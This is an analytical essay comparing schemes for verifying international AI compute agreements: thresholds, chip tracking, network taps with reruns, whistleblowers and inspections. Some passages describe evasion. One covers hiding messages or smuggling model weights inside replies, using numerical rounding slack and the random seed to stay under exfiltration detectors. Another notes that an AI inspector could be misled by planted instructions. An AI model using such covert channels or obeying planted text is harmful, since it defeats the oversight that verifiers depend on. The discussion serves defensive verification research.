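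The vagueness of "restricted research" is harder to answer. Two inspectors can agree that a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but they may disagree about whether an idea would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. For example, a hospital team trying to train a diagnostic model from fewer scans is doing permitted research on an application, but it may discover a method that lets any model learn from less data. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk summarised by FAR.AI, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

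The draft relies mostly on institutions to settle which research is allowed. Researchers could ask the Research Controls division whether a project is allowed, and domestic agencies would provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The head of the technical body could change the boundary immediately for up to thirty days if waiting would create a security risk. This helps the rules keep up with new methods but makes it harder for researchers to know in advance what will be illegal. Scher's 2026 paper deliberately leaves the boundary open. It suggests that researchers register their plans in advance but concedes that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult.

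A mistake about the boundary could lead to an attack, because Scher and colleagues include violations of the research rules among the grounds for "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. A state would need credible evidence that the activity was aimed at superintelligence, and could use force only as a last resort. The Executive Council would review whether the action was necessary and proportionate, but in an emergency the review could come after the strike.

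## The schemes side by side: what each includes and leaves out

Most of the schemes deal mainly with chips, but MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research. Only Koopmanschap and Barten appear to have published a side-by-side comparison. Their July 2026 paper sorts the policies in eight documents by the problem each policy is meant to solve.

### Escape, acquisition and hidden capacity

One scheme requires a control regime for any computing capacity large enough to be used to break an agreement. AI chips would be kept in monitored facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips are doing and have them switched off.

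Suppose a country owns 50,000 AI chips when it joins an agreement and moves 45,000 of them into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten call the 5,000 chips it kept back hidden capacity. If the country buys 10,000 more chips the next year and they never reach a monitored facility, that is uncontrolled acquisition. If somebody uses the 45,000 monitored chips for a forbidden training run, that is escape from the control regime, even though the chips never left the facilities.

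This division is adapted from the articles on chips in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. One advantage is that it shows how the problems depend on each other. If the authorities reliably track every new chip, they need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins.

Five of the eight documents are already familiar: those led by Wasil, Baker and Harack, and the two from MIRI. The other three are policy plans. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware controls, tracking systems and legal restrictions that would stop training runs above a limit. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) relies on licences for developers and data centres. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would cap the computation used both to train AI systems and to run them.

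Koopmanschap and Barten group the policies into 34 categories. A proposal gets a mark in a category if it contains at least one policy of that kind.

| Sub-problem | Solved when | Categories | Marks, out of all possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | 15 | 56 of 120 (47%) |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | All new chips in scope reach monitored facilities | 11 | 34 of 88 (39%) |
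| Detecting hidden capacity | The authorities have found all existing chips in scope and placed them under monitoring | 8 | 30 of 64 (47%) |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that existing proposals concentrate on preventing escape and neglect the other two sub-problems, hidden capacity and acquisition. The number of categories supports this conclusion, but that number depends on how finely they divided the policies. For example, they put visual and infrared satellite surveillance in one category but gave aerial surveillance its own. The share of marks, however, is as high for hidden capacity as for escape, and is lower only for acquisition.

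The number of marks also varies widely between schemes. The draft treaty has 26 of a possible 34, Scher and Thiergart's report has 24, and Aguirre's plan has eight. Neither Aguirre's plan nor Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan has any marks for detecting hidden capacity.

Several categories are rules that somebody would have to verify states follow, rather than verification mechanisms. Five of the eleven under acquisition are export controls, production caps and a ban on cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing AI governance to taxation. An employer that withholds tax from wages prevents a violation, while an auditor who examines last year's accounts checks whether one occurred.

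A mark also doesn't show who does the checking. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside how the United States and China would each verify that the other was enforcing the rules at home. This matters most for the licensing categories. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group that Miotti leads, a US agency would issue the licences. A foreign government would learn little from such a licence unless it could check the agency. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, makes a related criticism of Miotti's plan, which depends on national regulators being adequately independent of politics. The essay uses Chinese technology, financial and energy regulation to show how enforcement can fail.

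### Checking the marks against the original documents

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil and colleagues, includes chip-based reporting among its ten methods. Firmware on the chips would detect a forbidden use and raise an alarm. Inspectors would also read activity logs from the chips. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten do not mark the paper as covering on-chip verification. They do not mark it for interviews either, although it recommends them both for inspecting developers and for reaching potential whistleblowers. Their decision not to mark it for compute usage reporting is easier to defend, if that category means regular reports from owners instead of automatic alarms.

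The column for Al Ramiah and colleagues has more gaps, including no mark for either on-chip or off-chip verification. They want to seal each powerful chip in a tamper-proof box with a small "supervisor" processor, which could be part of the chip or a separate device. The supervisor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result of a training run, recording how much computation went into it. A Verifier could add up the receipts to learn the total FLOP used to produce the finished weights.

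It also has none for a chip location registry or chip factory inspections, although the text proposes both. The text briefly mentions satellite and energy monitoring to find unauthorised clusters, but the tables leave this out, though it would fill two of the empty cells under hidden capacity. Koopmanschap helped write both documents, so unfamiliarity can't explain these six omissions.

Aguirre's plan should have at least two more marks, one for on-chip verification and one for export controls. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, hardware in a large, fast-connected cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would also receive data about what the hardware was doing. Countries that signed the agreement would also use export controls to keep high-end hardware from those that did not.

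Some blanks are correct. For example, Baker and colleagues rely heavily on power meters but have no mark for power monitoring, because that category covers the search for undeclared sites and their meters are at declared ones.

The three documents have 28 marks and should have at least ten more. Six of the missing marks belong to the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which would then have 16, one more than the study by Baker and colleagues. The texts by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Wasil and colleagues support the marks they were given, so the comparison is a good guide to what a proposal contains, but a blank cell is poor evidence that a proposal lacks something.

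A passing mention also gets the same mark in the comparison as a worked-out design, so a proposal with more marks is not necessarily stronger.

### Four sets of thresholds

Four of the eight documents specify compute thresholds, which Koopmanschap and Barten list separately. The other four focus on verification and leave the parties to set the thresholds.

| Rule | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
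|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban on further training above | – | 10^23 FLOP | – | – |
| Ban on computing speed above | – | – | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Licence or monitoring for training above | – | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Licence for modifying a model | – | – | If the change increases its capabilities | – |
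| Licence or monitoring for computing speed above | – | 16 H100s | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The compute thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of 1,000. The draft treaty would ban a run of 10^26 FLOP, but Miotti's plan would allow it with a licence. The lowest limits on computing speed are 10^17 FLOP/s (roughly 100 H100s), 10^18 FLOP/s (roughly 1,000 H100s) and, in the draft treaty, 16 H100s.

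Most of the numbers in the table match other documents. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the same two bans, and ControlAI uses the same two licence levels that the table gives for Miotti's plan. The table seems to be mistaken in listing 10^25 as a ban for Al Ramiah and colleagues. They mention this figure as one that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would trigger more scrutiny. They suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to adjust a threshold over time.

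Two of Aguirre's four numbers are hard to compare with those in other schemes. His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running an AI system, whereas ControlAI's licence level of 10^17 applies to a data centre's capacity. His count of training compute is also unusually broad, because it includes data preparation and, for a distilled model (one trained on a larger model's output), the larger model's training. If a developer spends 10^24 FLOP on a small model that learns from one that took 10^26, Keep the Future Human would give the small model a total of more than 10^26. A Verifier using his definition would need records from every earlier model that contributed, perhaps including some from other companies.

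### Seven targets instead of one

Koopmanschap and Barten limit their comparison to agreements that rely on controlling hardware, specifically AI accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. Their scheme covers training data only indirectly, through two categories for auditing declared training runs, and has no separate category for weights. The closest it comes to covering research is monitoring researchers' employment, which they treat as a clue to hidden chips. For deployment, it includes a category for licensing developers and users.

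The comparison therefore leaves out much of what the eight documents propose. *Keep the Future Human* would base deployment conditions on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. A system strong in two of these respects would need independent audits and a safety case, a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low. *Local detours on a narrow path* reports that *A Narrow Path* restricts AI that improves itself and requires a safety case before deployment. The comparison also omits almost all of the research half of the draft treaty.

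The next table compares the schemes on all seven verification targets. "Yes" means the scheme includes the item as a target in its own right. "Via compute" means the Verifier checks it only by examining a computation or training run, and "no" means the scheme does not include it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's five headings are too brief to classify this way.

| Scheme | Chip production and supply | Location of chips and data centres | Use of chips | Training data | Algorithms and research | Weights and capabilities | Deployment |
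|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via compute | Via compute | Via compute | No |
| Baker's nuclear study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via compute | Via compute | Via compute | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via compute | Via compute | No | No |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via compute | Via compute | Yes | Via compute |
| Reuel and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via compute | Yes | Yes |
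| Baker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via compute | Via compute | Via compute | Via compute |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via compute | Via compute | Via compute | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues, with Scher's research catalogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via compute | Yes | Yes | Via compute |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via compute | Via compute | No | No |

A "yes" does not indicate whether verification would work. Harack and colleagues' scheme has a "yes" for deployment because it treats AI-enabled weapons as a separate family, although they have doubts about verifying rules on these weapons.

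Some of the cells are open to dispute, including those for models, data and code in Baker and colleagues' scheme. The scheme has a separate subgoal for the properties of all three, which could justify a "yes" for each, but its Verifier uses compute accounting to establish which models and data to test. The subgoal therefore doesn't apply to models too small to show up in the accounts.

The developer inspections that Wasil and colleagues propose are harder to classify. Inspectors could carry them out without examining any chips, but they would be looking for unauthorised training runs, so data and algorithms count as "via compute". Someone who classified by the source of evidence would reasonably mark them "yes". Wasil and colleagues also want inspectors to check that developers carry out model evaluations properly, but they leave the verification of evaluation rules to future research, so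 weights and capabilities get a "no".

Baker's nuclear study has the same entries as Shavit's because Baker relies on Shavit's mechanisms for what happens on the chips. Reuel and colleagues have a "no" for chip production because they place supply-chain mapping under monitoring rather than verification. Their only "via compute" entry is for algorithms, because their verification problems concern existing systems.

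Harack and colleagues suggest personnel controls but do not build them into a scheme, and the method they work out in detail tests only code from a declared run. Scher's catalogue does include mechanisms aimed at research teams. It also includes tests for unexplained gains in capability and measures to stop weights from spreading, which is why it has a "yes" under weights and capabilities.

The three columns on chips contain 26 "yes" entries out of 27. The four columns on data, algorithms, weights and deployment contain 36 entries, of which seven are "yes" and 23 are "via compute". Coverage in these four columns therefore depends mostly on how well the Verifier can see large computations. That may be enough for a rule on the data used to train a frontier model, but it is much less useful for a dataset that matters in small quantities or a model that runs on a few chips.

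Only Reuel and colleagues' scheme treats training data as a separate target, and it was not designed for agreements between states.

### Six violations

**An undeclared training run in a declared data centre.** Suppose a company reports all its chips but leaves out one large training run. Nearly every scheme has an obvious category for this violation. Baker and colleagues would put it under subgoal 2.A, undeclared uses of declared clusters. Shavit would treat it as a run without a training record, and Wasil and colleagues as unauthorised training. Reuel and colleagues cover it only partly, under compute workloads, because nobody has made a claim to check.

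A hidden data centre with 5,000 accelerators falls under subgoal 2.B in Baker and colleagues' scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten would call it hidden capacity, and Scher and Thiergart would count it as a failure to locate compute. Baker's nuclear study treats undeclared locations as one of its main concerns.

Two schemes cover undeclared sites less directly. Shavit's scheme requires a complete list of chips but covers inspecting the listed chips in more detail than finding unlisted ones. Harack and colleagues would look for undeclared sites through the power grid, but their commitment scheme does not cover them. Reuel and colleagues do not include undeclared sites under verification.

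The thresholds determine what makes such a site illegal. If its accelerators were H100s, they could perform about 5 × 10^18 operations a second. That is below the level Aguirre's plan bans outright but high enough to require the governor's permission, so the offence would be running the cluster without that permission. Under the draft treaty, keeping even 17 H100s together outside a declared facility would be an offence.

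A developer may report a training run accurately except for the data used. Baker and colleagues would assign this case to 1.A, because the run did not take place as described. To expose the mismatch, Shavit proposes repeating stretches of the training, and Harack and colleagues propose commitments. Reuel and colleagues list the problem under training data.

Aguirre's plan covers this violation better than its eight marks suggest. The hardware features in Keep the Future Human include "attested training", which gives cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used to make a model. The receipts proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues record how much computation went into the weights but nothing about the content of the data, so they would not help in the same way.

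Suppose a small team uses eight H100 accelerators to look for a training method that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper. Only Scher and colleagues prohibit the research itself and propose ways to verify the ban. Their treaty allows up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities, so its chip rules would not apply to the team, but its research rules would.

ControlAI would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, even below its compute thresholds. This ban could cover the work if an AI system did it, but the brief does not explain how a foreign government would check. Koopmanschap and Barten mention research bans only as a topic for future work, because such bans might slow the fall in the compute needed for a violation. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude computing on this scale.

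Someone could obtain the weights of a restricted model and run it on a small cluster of a few dozen chips. Scher and Thiergart's report and Scher's research catalogue both include this case, but they focus mainly on keeping the weights from getting out. Reuel and colleagues would put the theft under security, not verification.

Model locking, proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is the mechanism closest to this violation, but the comparison omits it. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only authorised chips with the right key could then run the model. An oversight body would hold the keys and release them after assessing the risks. This would restrict a thief's use of the file, but not the original developer's internal use of the model. It also would not protect models trained on ordinary chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate from Scher and Thiergart that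 the technology is one to five years away.

**A prohibited function in a weapon.** Suppose states agree that no AI system may choose targets for a certain class of missile, and one state installs such a system anyway. Harack and colleagues cover this case most clearly, in their family of rules on AI-enabled weapons. Wasil and colleagues mention agreements not to use AI in nuclear systems but leave their verification to later work. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their approach could support, but only where the rule concerns large-scale use of chips, which the missile does not need.

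All the schemes cover the undeclared run at least partly, and most do the same for the hidden data centre and the false data. Fewer cover the research team, the copied model or the missile, mainly because none of these requires a large computation that a Verifier could look for.

### The same objects under different names

Although the schemes use different terms, most include checks for undeclared chips and for forbidden uses of known chips, and several propose the same kinds of evidence and control.

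| Common idea | Some of its names |
|---|---|
| Finding chips or data centres that nobody declared | Undeclared clusters (Baker and colleagues); unauthorised data centres (Wasil and colleagues); locating AI compute (Scher and Thiergart); hidden capacity (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Detecting forbidden use of known chips | Undeclared uses (Baker and colleagues); unauthorised training (Wasil and colleagues); escape from the control regime (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
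| Linking a model to the computation that produced it | Training records (Shavit); commitments (Harack and colleagues); attested training (Aguirre); receipts (Al Ramiah and colleagues) |
| Making chips depend on permission | Compliance-locked chips (Baker and colleagues); offline licensing (Al Ramiah and colleagues); metered training or use (Aguirre) |

These names overlap in meaning but are not exact synonyms. "Escape" covers both a false account of a declared run and a run that nobody declared. Baker and colleagues check these separately because each needs different evidence. Conversely, Baker and colleagues put a secret data centre built from newly smuggled chips under a single subgoal, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten would count the smuggling as uncontrolled acquisition and would normally use "hidden capacity" for chips that existed before the agreement. "Unauthorised training" is broader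 than either term because it can happen in a declared data centre or a secret one.

The schemes agree partly because some of them borrow from others. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, and Koopmanschap and Barten built their three sub-problems on a treaty that Scher also helped to write. Several of the later schemes include Shavit's method of repeating parts of a training run. If it turned out not to work between rival states, they would all have the same gap.

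## First disagreement: can chips, attached devices or people carry an agreement?

Researchers propose nearly the same mechanisms but disagree about which ones an agreement could depend on. Baker and colleagues write that each of their six layers, fully built, "could verify compliance on its own", and three of the six consist only of whistleblower programmes, interviews or intelligence work. Harack and colleagues would give staff a supporting role when the stakes are high, and they expect states to install devices around chips before adding new functions to the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart would send in inspectors wherever the technology isn't ready. Scher's later catalogue, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, ranks whistleblowers first and intelligence second for finding covert projects.

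The claim by Baker and colleagues is more cautious than it sounds, because it concerns full implementations, which nobody has built. They say it is unclear how effective any of the three personnel-based layers would be, and they expect states to be able to evade the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. They describe what might eventually be possible, whereas Scher and Thiergart asked what governments could do almost immediately.

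### Hidden sites and known chips

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the Verifier is looking for. Scher's ranking applies to secret projects, and for declared chips he recommends other methods, such as reviewing training code. Harack and colleagues prefer attached devices for data centres that the Verifier already knows about. A network tap, for example, provides no evidence about a building where nobody has installed one. A government could therefore accept both positions without contradiction.

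"People" also covers two different roles. A whistleblower works for the Prover and may be loyal to it, while an inspector works for the Verifier. Harack and colleagues worry that a state will prevent the Verifier from reaching its witnesses. That concern doesn't apply to Scher and Thiergart's inspectors, who count chips and install cameras.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses both kinds of evidence. Its technical body would learn of secret activity mainly from governments' own intelligence, but also from whistleblowers, and would follow up suspicions with short-notice inspections. At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measurements and reruns.

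Two real disagreements are left. One is whether the Verifier of a known data centre should trust on-chip features or devices around the chips. The other is whether testimony could ever be enough by itself.

### Security features on the chips

A chip that signs a record of its own work would give the Verifier the most direct evidence, and parts of the technology already exist. Baker and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute has run trial safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined using confidential computing. But everyone in that trial presumably wanted it to succeed, while under a treaty the chips' owner may be trying to defeat the verification.

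Hardware security has a poor record against determined attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies, though the count partly reflects how hard people looked. There are signs of improvement. Breaking the startup protection on iPhones was common in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones with software several years out of date.

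The supply chain is a harder problem, because the Verifier may distrust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage would have been very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms controllers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

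Time and cost count against on-chip features too. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly Nvidia's data-centre shipments in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten's more recent count of about 20 million frontier AI chips suggests that a full replacement would now cost several times as much. States could instead wait for owners to replace their chips in the normal course of business, but this would take years and leave older chips unmonitored in the meantime.

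Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing features may turn out to be secure enough, but a rival state has little reason to assume they are, given the evidence so far.

### Devices around the chips

Cankaya's system overview describes equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. It is a working draft, hosted by MIRI, that invites experts to find its faults.

Suppose a company uses a group of a few hundred chips to answer customers' requests. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a tap on the group's outside connection sends the Verifier only hashes of the traffic. The company keeps the traffic itself and a list of which part belongs to which job. Later the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the company must feed the matching traffic into a sealed room in its own data centre. At least three sets of computers there repeat the job and check it against the agreement's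 rules. The Prover trusts one set, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the rest. The computers release a verdict only if all the sets reach the same result. In the arrangement Cankaya and colleagues prefer, the files never leave the company's premises, whereas Harack and colleagues would send encrypted files to a neutral data centre.

Repeating the job takes powerful AI chips, and neither side can prove that these are uncompromised. Cankaya would therefore give the chips the inputs but withhold the company's claimed answer, so that a compromised chip can't copy it. A small, simple processor, built by the party relying on it, would then compare the two answers.

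The Verifier relies on random sampling, as Shavit's inspectors do. With 3,000 checks, it has a 95% chance of catching a company that falsifies one record in a thousand, however large the data centre is. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, one record in a thousand is roughly the output of 200 chips.

The 95% figure assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. But AI chips round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can vary, so rerunning honestly recorded work may produce a slightly different answer. If the Verifier tolerates small differences, the Prover can use them to hide messages in a model's replies, including the results of undeclared work.

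Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues measured how much room this leaves to hide information in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). They studied a related crime, in which an attacker who controls a company's server smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary replies. They tested their detector on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On a 30-billion-weight model, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum, making the theft take more than 200 times as long, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

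The remaining 0.5% matters at scale. Cankaya and colleagues convert it to about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word) and apply it to a large data centre:

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a Prover could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and the Prover controls every reply. Even so, Cankaya and colleagues consider it by far the largest remaining leak in their design. By comparison, a Prover could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures.

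False alarms are the other difficulty. If each of 3,000 checks had a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest company would face about 30 false accusations per round. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this with a test that accumulates evidence from one reply to the next. The Verifier chooses the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the test stays below it however long the monitoring lasts. Across four models, the test quickly caught every attacker who ignored the random seed, the number that determines how the model picks among likely words. It missed some attackers who took the seed into account and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token in 250 replies. A busy data centre produces far more replies than that, so a longer test might catch more of them, but a small secret such as a password could already have leaked.

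The alternative is to make reruns match exactly. Cankaya reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, by recording details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. The software that imitates the original chip's rounding is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not optimised it for speed. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating an entire AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computation as running it. Imitating only the rounding should take less, and random sampling limits how often the Verifier has to do it.

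**Training or inference?** Many proposed rules require knowing only roughly what chips are doing, such as whether they are training a model or running a finished one. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI system used measurements such as a cluster's power use, temperature and memory use to judge whether the cluster was training and how large the model was. A state could try to disguise its work from such a system, which is why Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors see the code first. An AI inspector that reads the company's text could also be misled by instructions planted in it.

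**Cost and readiness.** Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to be ready to install within weeks or months. Nobody has yet met these targets in a working data centre. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' requests for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of answering them. But precise measurement might require a separate device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error.

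Training is harder to monitor than inference. A single tap captures the important traffic from a few hundred chips answering requests, but a large training run spreads over many such groups, so the Verifier must either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the very fast connections inside it. Engineers have yet to establish whether passive optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

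Mathematical proofs might one day replace the sealed room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company could show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly.

Hardware trials have only begun. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software. The simulation ran at about 39 million bits per second, some 2,500 times slower than one typical data-centre connection, although they point to similar devices that run at full speed. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a pilot with network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo designs this kind of hardware, so it has an interest in demand for it. The post describes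 work in progress and contains no error rates.

Off-chip devices still have a clear advantage over on-chip features. If testers find a flaw in a tap, the parties can replace the tap and keep the AI chips. But the devices don't remove the need for people. Cankaya's design requires guards, cameras and random inspections, because a state could otherwise run a cable around the tap. Cankaya expects these measures to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

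### Witnesses and inspectors

Whistleblower programmes are backed by better figures than any other mechanism in this dispute. The SEC, which polices US financial markets, awarded informants about $600 million in 2023. Since awards cannot exceed 30% of the penalties, the informants' reports must have contributed to at least $2 billion in penalties.

The SEC's informants report companies to their own government, which protects them and can demand the company's records. Under an AI treaty, an engineer might have to report the government itself to a foreign rival. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and Baker and colleagues would have employees regularly visit a building that the Verifier guards. Both ideas are sensible, but the SEC's figures don't measure how well they would work.

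Whistleblowers could be more useful against sabotage of the monitoring equipment. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking chips. A Verifier could plausibly give most of them a chance to report any request for help in defeating a treaty device.

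The case for interviews is weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a legal precedent by giving inspectors the right to question staff at a facility, but nobody has a dependable way to tell whether the staff are lying. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all personnel, although Scher notes that scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening. He would use a suspicious result only as a reason to look further.

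The record of inspections is mixed. Baker's study of nuclear treaties recounts that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection. Before the 2003 invasion, by contrast, intelligence agencies were overconfident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Cankaya uses the episode to warn against escalating on ambiguous evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections provide no clear evidence either way, because no state has ever requested one. The option of requesting them may have deterred violations, or governments may have been reluctant to use it.

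Intelligence and inspection work best together. Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Inspectors can use a spy's report to decide where to go, and they may return with evidence that other governments can examine. None of these precedents shows a treaty surviving on testimony alone. There is therefore much less support for the claim that a personnel-based layer could verify compliance by itself than for the weaker claim that it would catch some violations.

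For hidden sites, the evidence favours informants and intelligence first, with inspections to confirm what they report and chip tracking to limit how many new sites a state can build. For known chips, inspectors with cameras rank first today because they can start almost immediately. If trials go well, taps and reruns should rank above inspectors, since they can check what the chips computed without anyone having to read the code or inform on an employer. On-chip features rank last for now, mainly because neither rival has good reason to trust chips that the other may have designed, made or altered.

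### What would settle it

The most informative experiment would be an adversarial pilot in a data centre serving real customers. One team would install the monitoring equipment, and a second team, with the skills of a state agency and control of the building, would try to carry out an undeclared training run. The second team should receive a complete copy of the equipment in advance because, as Cankaya points out, a real state would rehearse its attacks in secret.

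The organisers would need to publish how much forbidden computation went unnoticed, how many false alarms the system raised, how much it slowed the customers' work and what secrets it leaked. If the attackers could hide only a few chips' worth of work after months of trying, Harack and colleagues' reliance on attached devices would look justified. If they hid thousands of chips' worth, governments would still need inspectors with much wider access, or chips that don't yet exist. The organisers could also conceal the violation from most of the staff and let interviewers look for it. This would be a weaker test, because employees in an exercise don't risk prison for talking.

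Something close to the first half of this experiment is under way. Amodo says that Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification mechanisms on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers has authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the US think tank IFP, recommends going further, with shared hardware for testing, prize competitions and a data centre built to be fully verifiable.

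The American and Chinese governments would have to test the equipment together, because a successful trial by one would not show that the other should trust it. They could model the test on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

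## Second disagreement: how small a cluster must verification reach?

Taps and reruns can't help with a building the Verifier doesn't know about. Small buildings are harder to find than large ones, so the difficulty of verification depends heavily on how small a cluster could break the agreement.

### Different sizes for different purposes

Baker and colleagues cover the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They count computing power rather than buildings, so 4,000 chips in forty warehouses are within their scope if one organisation controls them all. They intend this limit to roughly match the scale of near-frontier development. They avoid defining it by today's leading chips because industrial hardware eventually becomes consumer hardware.

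Harack and colleagues want verification to cover small sites too, because one of their pessimistic assumptions is that developers can train large models across many distant data centres.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest threshold, with monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. They admit that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous capabilities. They prefer a low limit because they think setting it too high would do enormous damage, and they would let the parties change it later.

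These positions differ partly because the agreements have different purposes. Baker and colleagues want to oversee the most advanced AI, which uses more hardware every year, so a Verifier can look for larger and larger clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Scher and colleagues want to keep everyone below a certain level of capability. The computation needed to reach any given level keeps falling, so a Verifier enforcing this halt has to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

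### A training run on 500 chips

Suppose a state hides 500 H100s, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is 40% of a maximum of about 10^15, as in the earlier example of compute accounting. To perform 10^24 operations, the cluster needs

10^24 / (500 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

The run would then be at the limit above which the draft treaty bans training. The chips would cost about $16 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for sixteen H100s. In about 290 days, the same cluster could match the 5 × 10^24 FLOP they report for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

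Under the draft treaty, the state commits a violation as soon as it puts the chips together outside a declared facility. The run is a second violation if it exceeds 10^22 FLOP without approval and monitoring, and above 10^24 FLOP it is banned outright. Baker and colleagues chose a scope that excludes both violations.

The 58-day figure depends on the assumed speed. According to Epoch AI, an H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, a less exact form of arithmetic. At half that speed, the run would take 23 days. If the engineers achieved only half the speed originally assumed, it would take about 116 days, which a patient state could still accept.

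The total computation matters more. With the original assumption, the times are:

| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58 days | 1.6 years | 16 years | 160 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A Verifier who can reliably find sites with 10,000 chips can do a lot to support a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the level in Miotti's and Aguirre's plans, but very little to support one at 10^24 FLOP.

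### What a search from outside can find

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size each policy stops working, which they call its enforcement breaking point. For hidden data centres, they compare the visible equipment and power use of sites of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Other users with similar equipment or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, large campuses |
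| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

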